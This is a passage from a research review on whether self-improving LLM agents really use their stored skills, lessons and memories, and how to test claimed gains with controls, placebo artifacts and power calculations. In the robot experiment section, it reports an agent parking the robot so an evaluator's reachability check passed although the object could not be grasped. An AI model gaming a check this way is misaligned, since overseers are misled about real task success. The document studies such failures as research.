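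The cheaper models read at least one skill in 93% to 100% of attempts at banking support and office operations, and in 98% to 100% of attempts at tasks involving everyday apps, depending on the model and level of reasoning effort. With skills available, success rates rose by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points.

This experiment made it unusually easy for agents to load skills. Each agent had a list of skills in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a task, and a dedicated tool for reading them. Many of the skills also came from successful attempts at the same tasks the agents now faced. The experiment skipped the search that agents must do first in the commercial service, where a poor search could miss a relevant skill.

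The cheaper models read a skill in at least 93% of their attempts, but that doesn't mean the skills were useful. Claude Opus 5.5 never solved 30 of the 97 banking tasks, so no skill came from a successful attempt at any of them. These tasks made up 31% of the cheaper models' attempts, so in at least 24% of all attempts, a model read a skill even though none existed from its own task. The success rate on those 30 tasks rose by only 0.6 percentage points (95% interval: −2.2 to +4.0).

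### Skills used at each step

The rate of skill use per step can look low even if an agent uses skills on most tasks. *SkillAny* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns skills while working on simulated websites. Each skill is a short program, such as one that fills in and submits a form. Before every action, the system retrieves five skills that fit the task and the current page. It prompts the agent to prefer a skill if it matches what the agent needs.

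With GPT-4.1, the agent used a skill in 56% of its steps on a shopping site, 53% on a map site, 47% on a shop-administration site, 38% on a discussion forum and 31% on GitLab, a site for managing code. These figures come from single runs and include the first tasks, when the skill library was still empty.

The agent took about five steps per task. If every step had the same independent chance of using a skill, a rate of 31% per step would mean that the agent used at least one skill on 84% of tasks, and a rate of 56% would mean 98%. The real shares are probably lower, since skill use is likely to cluster in some tasks. Still, the agent could have used skills on most tasks, so the rates per step don't conflict with Chalef and colleagues' results.

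Timing can also matter when a system offers a skill, because a program for filling in an address form is of little use until the agent reaches the form. When Li and colleagues' system chose these short skills only at the start of each task, the agent completed 27.4% of shopping tasks. Choosing again at every step raised this to 34.6%.

Part of that gain came from a filter that keeps near-identical skills from filling the list. Without the filter, choosing skills at every step gave a success rate of 31.1% on the shopping site and 31.4% on the forum, slightly below the forum's 32.5% from choosing once. Success rates are only indirect evidence of whether the agent used more skills when it was offered better ones.

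### Why the rates differ so much

How often skills are read clearly depends on the model. With the same Codex software and the same 83 skills, GPT-5.5 read skills in every audit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in none. Gao and colleagues' results don't fit well with their conclusion that the model's capability is the main factor. When run without skills, Opus 4.8 found more vulnerabilities than Gemini 3.5 Flash. But when skills were available, Opus read none, while Gemini read them in 13 audits. A model's tendency to consult skills may matter more than its general ability.

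How often agents read skills also depends on the set-up. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read a skill in only one of 120 audits across three kinds of agent software, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a different model from the same developer, read one in at least 93% of attempts in Chalef and colleagues' experiment. The difference between the models may explain some of the gap, but Chalef and colleagues also provided a reading tool and skills that closely matched the tasks. The auditing agents had a collection of 83 general guides from public sources, 20 of which didn't specify when an agent should use them.

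The number of skills is a less likely explanation for the gap between these two studies. The auditing agents chose from 83 skills, while Chalef and colleagues' agents chose from 31 on banking tasks and 62 on app tasks. Much larger libraries could still cause problems, because each additional skill is another possible wrong choice.

Lee and colleagues plan to separate these factors by running 20,400 trials with two models, each in four kinds of agent software. The trials will vary the detail in skill names and descriptions, the wording of the task, and the number of skills, from one to 140. The instructions about skills will range from none, to "Use skills where relevant", to stronger orders.

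Lee and colleagues' paper is a registered report, which sets out the methods before data collection, so it contains no loading rates yet. The eventual results will be more useful for learning what changes the loading rate than for estimating a typical one, because the researchers will first revise their tasks and skills until Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 loads the right skill in 60 out of 60 trials. Most conditions will then have ten trials each, and two such conditions will have to differ by at least 40 percentage points to count as statistically different.

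### When not loading a skill is correct

An agent shouldn't load a skill that has nothing to do with its task, and it may gain little from a relevant skill if it already knows the procedure. In the audits, 41 of the 83 skills addressed one common vulnerability. An agent that had read one of them might have had no reason to open the other 40.

The overall loading rate doesn't show whether the agent opens a rule on the tickets that need it. Suppose 50 of the shop's 1,000 tickets are holiday returns. An agent that opens the holiday rule on 50 tickets has the ideal loading rate of 5%, even if only 20 of those 50 are holiday returns. In that case, the agent has missed the rule on 30 tickets that needed it and opened it on 30 that didn't.

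To find these errors, someone has to label which skills are relevant to each task without looking at what the agent loaded. Gao and colleagues don't report such labels for their audits, so it isn't clear how many of the unread skills would have helped. Lee and colleagues write one clearly relevant skill for each kind of task. In some trials they will remove it to see whether a strong instruction to use skills makes the agent load an irrelevant one instead.

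### A robot that never called its new models

In the cases so far, the agent could have chosen to load the skill. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes an experiment in which a learning loop found and installed new capabilities, but the robot's software had no way to use them. The experiment included 123 rounds of attempted improvement over several weeks. The robot never completed the main task, which required about 15 steps to move mustard and mayonnaise from the counter to the top shelf of a fridge in a simulated kitchen.

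For each task, one language-model agent wrote a program that called skills such as finding or grasping an object. A second agent edited the skills after failures. If it decided that new code alone couldn't fix a problem, it could ask a third, a research agent, to find and install an outside model, such as one that recognises objects in images. Only people could change the evaluators, the tests and the loop's memory.

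The condiments started out of the robot's view, and the evaluator at first misidentified the cause of failure, so the agent kept adjusting how the robot chose among similar-looking objects. After a person corrected the evaluator to report that the target wasn't visible, the agent asked for a model that chooses where to look. It found a bug in the model it received, requested a repair and built a search skill that used the model. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it couldn't see. Over the experiment, the robot used eight models that the agents had introduced.

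Other evaluator errors misdirected the work. For many rounds, the evaluator treated an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agent learned to park the robot with the object almost exactly on the sphere's surface, which passed the check but left the robot unable to grasp the object.

The memory also recorded ideas as failures although nobody had tried them. The skill-editing agent could file a research request in either of two places, but the system treated requests in one place as changes to the robot's code. It tested each of these requests, found that the request didn't move the robot, and stored it as a failed attempt. The agent made one such request, for a better way to identify parts of the fridge, round after round, but no research was done. Eventually the agent read in its history that the request was already on file and didn't repeat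 it.

After people repaired the memory in the last phase of the experiment, the research agent registered new models in every round, including models that could interpret both images and language, which Wang had suggested for finding the top shelf. The deployed robot never called any of the eleven models that the agent first registered in those rounds.

This happened because the robot could use a new model only once some skill's code called it, and no part of the loop was responsible for adding that call. The research agent's job ended once a model answered a test query and broke nothing that the tests covered. It even registered the first image-and-language models in a category that the relevant code never checked. The number of new capabilities kept rising while the robot's behaviour on the fridge task stayed the same.

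At least one kind of unused model might have helped. In each of the last 20 rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes. Wang gave a small image-and-language model four recorded views from the robot's camera, and the model located the shelf in all of them. Four views are too few to show how reliable the model would be, and the robot would still have had to complete the rest of the task.

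The length of the task kept other improvements from having an effect. More than half of the fridge attempts failed at the first step, and almost none reached the fifth, so the robot rarely used the skills for later steps. If each of the first four steps succeeded half the time, the robot would reach the fifth in about 6% of attempts. A better skill that raised success at that step from 40% to 80% would then raise the success rate for the whole task by less than 0.3 percentage points, assuming each of the ten remaining steps succeeded 80% of the time. In round 118, a better grasping skill passed tests on new scenes, but the robot did not complete any task in the next five rounds.

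This was one run without a comparison group. People replaced the agents' language model partway through and later raised the replacement's reasoning effort. They also made 113 repairs to the evaluators, tests, memory and other parts the agents couldn't change, about two for every change the loop accepted. The experiment therefore can't show how often other loops leave new capabilities unused. Wang recommends that a loop count a new model as a capability only after a deployed skill has called it in a relevant situation, though the experiment didn't test this rule.

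## Does a lesson the agent has read change what it does?

An agent that has loaded the right lesson may ignore it, change its behaviour in an unintended way, or follow it exactly and get a worse result. So it helps to ask separately whether the agent's behaviour changes, whether the change matches the lesson, and whether the result improves.

Suppose the refund agent reads the stored rule that holiday purchases have a 60-day limit, then handles a holiday jacket returned after 35 days.

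| What the agent does | Does its behaviour change? | As the rule directs? | Does the result improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, as it would have without the rule | No | No | No |
| Asks for proof of purchase, then refuses | Yes | No | No |
| Pays at once, where it would otherwise have searched for the policy and then paid | Yes | Yes | No, but it saves a search |
| Pays, although the shop has since cut the holiday limit to 30 days | Yes | Yes | No, it gets worse |
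| Takes more care because its prompt contains advice of some kind, and finds the holiday policy itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pays a valid claim that it would otherwise have refused | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A success rate measures only the last column, so it can't distinguish an agent that ignored the rule from one that used it to save a search. Even if the rate rises after the rule is added, any block of text might have had the same effect. Testing whether the rule's content matters requires changing it and checking whether the agent's actions change to match.

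### Replacing lessons with nonsense

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the stored experience of four agent systems, using 13 models and nine benchmarks. They distinguish raw experience, the step-by-step record of an earlier successful attempt, from condensed experience, a short written lesson. ExpeL, Dynamic Cheatsheet and G-Memory give agents both kinds, while ReasoningBank gives them only condensed experience.

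The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the written lessons, corrupted some of the words, or replaced them with rows of meaningless symbols or irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." Such filler is a placebo artifact, which has the form of a real lesson but no useful content.

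Agents depended heavily on the raw records but much less on the lessons. In one experiment, a team of agents running Qwen3-235B attempted 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation and completed 78.4% of them. The team completed 47.8% when irrelevant records replaced the curated ones. When filler replaced the lessons, it completed 77.6%, one task fewer than normal. Irrelevant records can do harm by giving agents bad examples to copy, but removing the raw records also lowered scores on most tasks.

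ReasoningBank's developers had reported clear gains on WebArena's simulated websites. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on four groups of WebArena tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate in all four. But replacing the lessons with irrelevant statements or filler barely lowered the success rate and sometimes raised it slightly. Altering the lessons also had small or inconsistent effects with Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models.

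These results suggest that much of the benefit came from something other than the lessons' content. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence of a text block or its formatting may have been enough to help. For example, a section introduced as useful experience might prompt an agent to work more carefully, but they didn't test this. Chance could explain some of the smaller differences, because each group had only 106 to 187 tasks, which gives a success rate near 45% a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points.

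The corrupted lessons are weaker evidence than the filler because they stayed readable. One still included the instruction to look up the exact name "to verify identity and avoid confusion with similarly named individuals". An agent that did equally well with this version may still have understood it.

### What an unchanged score can hide

These experiments compared success rates, not the agents' actions, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that the agent behaved the same way. If a lesson makes the refund agent solve ten tickets it would otherwise have failed, but fail ten it would otherwise have solved, 20 results change and the success rate stays the same.

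Zhao and colleagues' examples show that lessons influence what agents do. They examined WebArena tasks that an agent solved without ReasoningBank's lessons but failed with them. In some, the agent pursued a task suggested by the lessons instead of the user's request. In others, it relied on wrong assumptions about the page or jumped to a conclusion. A few failures may have been chance, but in several the agent cited a lesson as its reason.

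In one case, a customer asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. One lesson advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. The agent followed this advice, reported a total of $2,126.32 from the order list, and failed the task. Without the lessons, it opened a different order, reported $365.42, and passed. That pass is doubtful because, according to another example in the paper, an order with the same number and total was placed in May 2023, so it couldn't have been cancelled in 2022.

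### Why agents might neglect written lessons

Zhao and colleagues propose three causes, one of which is that the lessons are too vague or don't fit the current task. This can't be the whole explanation. In ExpeL, the same model writes the lessons and later reads them, so larger models should have better lessons to read. Yet models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters all remained fairly insensitive to changes in the lessons.

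Another proposed cause is that models favour recent text. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output of several Qwen3 models. The lessons had little influence, the raw records had somewhat more, and the current attempt had the most in the models' later layers. But they measured this only just before the agent's final action, when a lesson about how to start the task might already have had its effect. The method also measures sensitivity to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of the text, and doesn't test whether a different lesson would change the action.

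The remaining cause is that some tasks don't require past experience. On two sets of 100 factual questions, Qwen3-32B with ExpeL scored 62 and 48 with its experience intact. With each of seven alterations to that experience, it scored 63 to 65 on one set and 43 to 47 on the other. Even the raw records made little difference here, probably because the model could already answer many of the questions.

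### Following recorded scores, even false ones

Examining an agent's choices directly gives better evidence of what it uses. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that changes one relationship in an agent's records at a time. Suppose the log gives strategy A a score of 0.9 and strategy B a score of 0.1. If the researcher swaps the scores, an agent that relies on them should switch from A to B, but it should still choose A if the researcher only changes the positions of the two complete records.

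OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed both parts of this test. It had to use a log of 24 earlier trials to choose one of four ways to select training data for a classifier. Across 48 sets of logs, swapping the scores changed about 81% of its choices, while moving complete records changed none. Astra always picked the option with the highest average score in the log, so its choice changed whenever the swap put a different option on top.

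Following the log made results worse when its scores were false. In a longer experiment with 48 tasks, Astra started with eight recorded trials, ran three new experiments and submitted a final design. Its average test score was 0.618 with the correct log and 0.359 with swapped scores, so the three new experiments weren't enough to make up for the false records. With the same false log, a simple random search averaged 0.443.

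Astra recovered better from swapped results when debugging code. In each of 24 tasks, it read the results of four earlier attempts and then chose from 12 possible fixes. Swapping those results changed its first choice in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%, and lowered its average score on hidden tests from 1.000 to 0.875.

Recorded scores are probably easier for an agent to use than ReasoningBank's lessons. The scores referred directly to the options in front of the agent and were its main evidence about which was best, whereas an agent given a general tip about using websites can also go by what it sees on the page. False labels in an agent's memory also do more harm the more the agent relies on that memory.

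### A robot that reacts to its memory but chooses wrongly

An agent's actions can respond to its memory without following it. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) tested this in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, using a simulated robot that takes a block from a tray and must later return it to the same tray. When the robot has to decide, the two trays it could choose are empty and look the same, so it can only tell which is right from its memory. This memory is a record of what the robot observed, not a written lesson.

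The researchers created pairs of histories that ended in exactly the same situation but called for different trays. They gave the robot's control model one history at a time and kept everything else the same, including the random numbers. The planned movements differed in all 64 pairs. The model chose the right tray 73% of the time; it would have scored 50% by ignoring its memory. But it chose correctly for both histories with all three sets of random numbers in only 20 pairs.

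Many of the errors involved one of the four locations, where the model was right 11.5% of the time, compared with at least 86.5% at the others. Before this test, it had completed all 20 ordinary attempts at the task, so the problem didn't show in its success rate.

A second task, swapping two blocks among three trays, showed even more clearly that the model could react to a change in the history without changing its choice. Changing the history altered the planned movement in all 24 pairs, but the model always headed for the same tray, so it was right exactly half the time.

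Memory did control the outcome in other tests with the same model. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's history partway through the first task with one that pointed to the opposite tray, the model went to that tray in all 48 attempts. In the swapping task, it succeeded in 26 of 36 attempts with its memory intact, in 6 when they erased its memory, and in 20 when they erased it and later restored a small part.

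A change in action needs to be compared with ordinary variation. In tests on a physical robot, swapping the memory shifted the planned joint positions by 0.0076 radians on average, while changing only the random numbers shifted them by 0.0674 radians, about nine times as much. A researcher who ran each condition once with different random numbers could easily mistake random variation for an effect of memory.

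### Fifty-five rule changes and no measurable gain

In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2026) traced written rules from the feedback that prompted them to their effect on later work. They built a team of agents that fixes reported issues in software projects. For each issue, one agent plans the work, another writes the code, a third reviews it, and a fourth responds to the review. The result is a pull request, a proposed change to the project's code.

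After every ten pull requests, another agent read the review comments and other records and proposed changes to the team's written rules. A gate called the Notary then accepted or rejected each proposal, using automatic checks and a language-model judge. Each proposal had to cite at least two review comments, or one comment and an earlier entry in the decision log. The Notary checked that this evidence existed and showed a repeated problem, but not that the new rule would fix it. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

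The study included two separate runs of the loop on each of two Python projects. Each run worked through 100 issues, so the four runs produced 400 pull requests, along with 40 rounds of proposals. The researchers then tested each run on 60 held-out issues, once with the original rules and once with the final ones, which added 480 pull requests for a total of 880.

The Notary admitted 55 of the 89 proposed changes. Of the 34 it rejected, 8 cited review comments that didn't exist, 25 had too little support, and 1 contained a contradiction. The admitted changes produced no measurable improvement. The agents passed the hidden tests in 62 of 240 attempts with the original rules and 56 of 240 with the final ones.

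One reason may be that the loop had very little feedback to learn from. The reviewer made only 0.45 comments per pull request, or four or five for each round of proposals. It commented on just 42% of the pull requests that later failed the hidden tests. Of the 48 learned rules in the final sets, 23 were generic advice, and 65% told the agents to "verify" something.

The researchers also planted rules whose effects were easy to see. One required the coding agent to put a comment beginning "# Changed:" in every file it modified, and the agent did so in 371 of 572 files (65%). Another required it to add a description beginning "Changed:" to every function it added or modified, and it did so in 130 of 789 (16%). Neither marking appeared without its rule, so the rules changed the agent's behaviour.

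The agent marked every file in 42% of pull requests but every function in 2%. The function rule usually required more separate actions, which may explain part of the difference. Compliance with the planted rules also doesn't show how often the agents followed the 48 learned ones, because following an instruction to verify something leaves no trace in the finished code.

### Why the null result doesn't mean zero effect

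The comparison on hidden tests depends on only the 16 pairs of attempts, out of 240, in which one attempt succeeded and the other failed. The attempt with the original rules succeeded in 11 of these, and the attempt with the final rules in 5. In the other pairs, both attempts succeeded (51) or both failed (173). If the choice of rules made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would happen by chance 21% of the time (p = 0.21).

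Treating the pairs as independent gives a rough 95% interval from a loss of 5.8 percentage points to a gain of 0.8. A large improvement on these issues is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. An improvement would have been hard to detect on most of the issues, since 103 of the 120 had the same result in all four attempts. The test also compared whole sets of rules, so a helpful rule and a harmful one could have cancelled each other out. It covered only one model, two projects and ten rounds of proposals per run.

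The rules may have changed the agents' behaviour without changing the results. A safeguard stopped the planning agent for getting stuck in a "spiral" in 71 of 240 attempts with the original rules and 52 with the final ones. However, this was one of ten comparisons, and the difference was no longer significant after correcting for all ten (p = 0.27).

Testing each rule by its effect on review comments would take far more data than the loop produced. Even with identical rules, the number of comments on the same issue differed between two runs with a standard deviation of 1.20. Suppose the researchers wanted an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 comments per pull request, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of paired runs they would need is

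(1.645 + 0.842)² × 1.20² ÷ 0.20² ≈ 223

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues put the number at about 225 for each variant of the rules, but each round of proposals drew on only ten pull requests.

### Instruction files and edits proposed by agents

Developers also write such rules by hand, in files such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that coding agents read when they work on a project. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite two studies of these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), by Gloaguen, Mündler and others, found that the files increased the cost of running agents by more than 20% on average without generally improving task success. The other study examined the files' edit histories and found that each edit added a net 4.9 instructions on average and that older instructions rarely disappeared.

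Agents' proposals for changing their own set-up have had mixed results. Treude and Baltes let Claude Code propose changes after its working sessions and tested whether each one reduced the action it targeted, according to a summary by Gullstrand Heander and colleagues. Of the seven changes with informative test results, two eliminated the action, one reduced it, and four did neither. Seven tests are too few to estimate a success rate, and an agent that stops an unwanted action may still fail the task.

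### Lost requirements and misapplied skills

An agent may follow most of a skill and still fail because it drops one requirement. *How Agent Skills Fail under Long Contexts* (2026) describes a code-auditing task in which the agent's output had to pass 24 checks. Codex with GPT-5.4-mini passed in 8 of 10 runs when its context contained about 11,000 characters. With about 299,000 characters, it passed in 3 of 10, whether or not the extra text was relevant. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and on a second task the agent passed every run regardless of context length.

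Even in the long runs, the agent covered more than 92% of the requirements, but small lapses add up when every requirement matters. If an agent meets each of 24 requirements 99% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it meets all of them in 79% of runs. At 95% per requirement, that falls to 29%. The agent passed all ten runs with a detailed external checklist, but only five of ten with just a general instruction to check its own work (p = 0.03).

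Agents also apply skills where they don't fit. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified 528 attempts in which an agent had a skill available. It put 10.0% of them in a single category for misapplying or ignoring the guidance. Some agents followed a skill mechanically and missed one of its conditions, while others kept relying on assumptions that no longer held. The model gave the same label to 0.8% of attempts in which the agent had received no guidance, so some of its labels were probably wrong.

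### When the content does help

The same experiments also give evidence that agents can benefit from what a skill says. Jiang and colleagues turned the same earlier attempts into either a cleaned-up record of the steps or a compact skill. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of attempts with the skill, 55.9% with the record and 59.1% with neither. The skill's advantage over the record was 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.4).

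This result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents depend more on raw records than on written lessons, because an agent can depend on a record and still do worse with it. Agents given the records ran out of time in 10.6% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for agents given skills. The skills were also more specific than ReasoningBank's short lessons. They mostly helped by giving the agent a procedure, such as an order of steps or a list of checks, and rarely by supplying facts it lacked.

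The quality of the source material also mattered. On Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59.4% of the time with no guidance, 75.5% with skills written from five successful attempts, and 51.6% with skills written from five failed attempts. This difference would be hard to explain if any block of text worked equally well.

Accurate outcome labels also made the skills more useful. In one test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the skill writer worked from three successful attempts and two failed ones. The agent succeeded 74.6% of the time when the skill writer was told which attempts had failed, 40.0% when it wasn't, and 50.0% without any skill.

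Another approach is to remind the agent of relevant information just before it needs it. In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a second agent that watches the first one work. After each step, this memory agent updates a store of facts, requirements and past attempts, then either sends a short reminder or stays silent. In one airline task, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The agent working alone paid compensation based on the claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the first agent to rely on the records.

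A requirement can get lost in a long context. The reminder addresses this by reaching the agent as it makes the relevant decision. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent.

| Agent doing the task | Benchmark | Tasks | Success without reminders | Success with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 85 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
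| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-bench | 278 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-bench | 278 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Wu and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for these results. The gain for Opus on Terminal-Bench is only two tasks. Sonnet's larger gains may come partly from a stronger model's advice. When Opus advised Sonnet on τ²-bench without a memory store, the success rate was 60.8%, almost as high as with the full system.

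The timing and selection of reminders seem to matter, but the evidence is limited. Showing Sonnet the whole memory store at every step gave a success rate of 58.6%, against 61.2% for the full system in the same tests. Sending a reminder at every step gave 61.5%, so the overall score shows no benefit from letting the memory agent stay silent.

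## How can a claimed improvement from a learning loop be tested?

Testing whether a learning loop improved an agent means comparing a version that has everything the loop stored with a version that has none of it. The refund shop's chart of weekly success rates shows only the agent that learned. The shop also needs a version that didn't learn, held-out tasks, and a way of judging the results that doesn't depend on which version produced them.

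After eight weeks of learning, the shop could freeze its store of rules and assign each new ticket at random to one of several versions of the agent. A reviewer would then check each decision against the policy without knowing which version made it. All the versions would get the same mix of customers in the same weeks, so a busy holiday season couldn't make one look better than another.

### Five versions of the agent

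An agent with learned rules can outperform the original agent for reasons unrelated to what the loop learned. Each control in the table isolates one of those reasons.

| Version | What the agent gets | Explanation it removes if the learned rules do better |
|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | The store as the loop left it | |
| No artifact | The original prompt | The tickets or the evaluator changed during the eight weeks |
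| Placebo artifact | Filler of the same length in the same place | Any block of text would have helped |
| Extra compute | No rules, but as much additional computation as the loop used | The gain came from more computation |
| Generic advice | Rules that a person or model wrote without seeing the loop's experience | Ordinary good instructions would have helped as much |

If the learned rules beat the original prompt but not the generic advice, they may still be useful, though the shop could have done as well without a learning loop.

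A test of a claimed improvement should compare the learning agent with the original agent on the same tasks. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) uses a baseline agent that follows the same task sequence but never updates its artifacts. It attributes a new capability to the loop only if the gain also appears on held-out tasks and persists under controlled changes to the environment.

Extra computation can produce a large gain by itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which retries alone raised one agent's success by 14.9 points. Memory can matter too. Another agent's success fell by 20.0 points when its long-term memory was removed, though it had three attempts both with and without the memory. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes a self-improving legal agent, varied the computing budget with the harness fixed and attributes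 the agent's improvement to the retained procedures rather than the extra compute. The compute-matched studies of maths libraries reached less favourable conclusions about stored items.

Stored material can also make every later task more expensive. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen evolved agents with the agents they started from. Eleven became more reliable, and eight of those eleven cost more per attempt. The refund shop should therefore give the control as much computation as the learning agent uses, both for learning and for each ticket. Since the shop's agent can't retry a payment, the control could use the extra computation to search and check before it acts.

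Sengupta compared his self-evolving system with a control whose added components did nothing. In one run of each condition on 52 coding tasks, the full system solved 28 against the control's 24 with one model, and 34 against 29 with another. Even if the full system solved every task that the control solved, gaps this large would occur by chance 12.5% and 6.3% of the time.

The control also needs as many attempts as the loop, so that both have the same chance of a lucky result. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) compares a loop that repairs skills for embodied agents with a control that writes new skills from scratch, without access to the earlier attempts or their results. Repair did better round by round, and its main effect was to make each round more reliable. But when the comparison used the best version from each side, repair won on hidden layouts in five of eight campaigns and the control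 in three, a split that chance could easily produce.

A team could also test whether rewriting alone helps by having a model rewrite the original prompt many times without feedback. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), thirty such rewrites of customer-service policies cut GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate from 64.0% to 25.6% and GPT-6.1-Sol's from 72.6% to 18.9%. A loop could easily beat a control like this and still do worse than the original prompt, so the comparison has to include the original too.

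### Tickets where the agent didn't open the rule

The main comparison should include every ticket where the rule was available, even if the agent never opened it. The agent chooses when to open a rule, and the tickets where it opens one differ from the rest.

Suppose the agent opens a rule on 30% of tickets, mostly hard ones. Without the rule, it would get 36% of those tickets right and 56% of the others, or 50% overall. The rule raises its success on the tickets where it is opened by 10 points, to 46%. If the shop looks only at the version with the rule, the rule appears harmful, because the agent succeeds on 46% of tickets where it opens the rule and 56% where it doesn't. Comparing all tickets in both versions shows a gain of 3 points, from 50% to 53%, because the rule adds 10 points on 30% of tickets.

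To estimate the rule's effect on the tickets where the agent opened it, the shop can divide the overall gain of 3 points by the share of those tickets, 0.30, which gives 10 points. This assumes that an unopened rule has no effect. Gao and colleagues' audits cast some doubt on that assumption, since some agents behaved differently when they had access to skills they never read.

A small overall gain takes many tickets to detect. If the shop accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, it needs roughly

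tickets per version = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. From a baseline of 50%, a 10-point gain takes about 390 tickets per version. A 3-point gain takes about 4,400.

Real effects can be as small as two or three points. When *SelfSearch* (2026) removed a self-improving coding agent's access to records of its earlier improvement attempts, the agent's success rate fell by 2.1 points with a GPT model and 2.9 with a DeepSeek model.

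The shop could test the holiday rule with fewer tickets by including only holiday returns. If the agent opens the rule on nearly all of them, the 10-point effect is barely diluted. The shop must select these tickets by something the agent can't influence, such as the order date.

On a benchmark, both versions can attempt the same tasks, and the comparison depends only on the tasks where their results differ. If they differ on 10% of tasks, both versions must attempt about 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870 tasks to detect a 3-point gain. The Notary study's power estimate also relied on pairing results this way. The shop can't pair its live tickets because each customer gets only one answer.

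### Repeating the whole loop

Testing one frozen store on more tickets gives a better estimate of that store's value, but a second run of the same loop might store different rules. To claim that the loop works, a team has to run it several times.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) reports 27 runs, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort. In each run, the model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, and revised it twice after receiving results from five games. The average score on those five games rose by 8.42 points on a 100-point scale. On 20 games that gave the model no feedback, it rose by 2.80 points (95% interval −1.44 to 7.35).

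Those two revisions may therefore have helped a little or not at all. Lehmann and Vahdati calculate that their study could reliably detect only average gains of about 6.5 points or more. They also ran one finished harness ten times on the same 20 games, and its scores had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so a change of a few points between two single evaluations is weak evidence of a real change in performance.

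Task order can also affect the measured improvement. According to DAIR.AI's summary of *The Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, the default order in some benchmarks acts as an unplanned curriculum, and much of the reported gain from memory depended on it. Benchmark studies should shuffle the tasks each time the loop is repeated.

### Why the winning version looks too good

Most loops try several changes and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because a change is more likely to be kept if luck raised its score.

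Suppose the shop tests four sets of rules on about 40 tickets each. Their true success rates vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and random error adds a standard deviation of 8 points to each measurement. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 8²) = 8.9 points. The highest of four normally distributed values is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the set with the highest measured rate scores about 9.2 points above the mean. On average, 4² ÷ (4² + 8²) = 20% of that difference is real, or 1.8 points.

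An acceptance rule can also make a harmful change look helpful. Suppose a change lowers success by 5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change will still appear to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about 2.6 points.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this error in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best if it scored higher than the current one on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 held-out items.

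After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a related decline in loops that run machine-learning experiments, where the agent's judgement of what to try next becomes less reliable as it accumulates successes.

In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, loops that chose between versions using 16 items finished with selection scores 13 to 20 points above their true held-out level. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The gap was also large in GEPA, a widely used method for rewriting prompts, as the table shows for 16 selection items.

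| Task | Gain on the selection items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank requests | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Maths problems | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

A loop that repeatedly uses the same tasks to choose between versions of an agent is training on those tasks, even if the agent never reads the answers. Giving the agent the test's criteria makes the problem worse. The multimodal survey cites work in which embodied agents improved after learning a simulator's success criteria, but the gains vanished when the criteria changed slightly. A trustworthy study therefore needs separate tasks for learning, for choosing between versions and for the final measurement. If a team changes the agent after seeing the final result, it needs new tasks for the next final measurement.

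### Gates that allow repeated checks

A team can also require stronger evidence before accepting a change. But if the team repeats an ordinary significance test after every task, it will accept many useless changes, just as repeated tests gave false alarms in Li's simulations.

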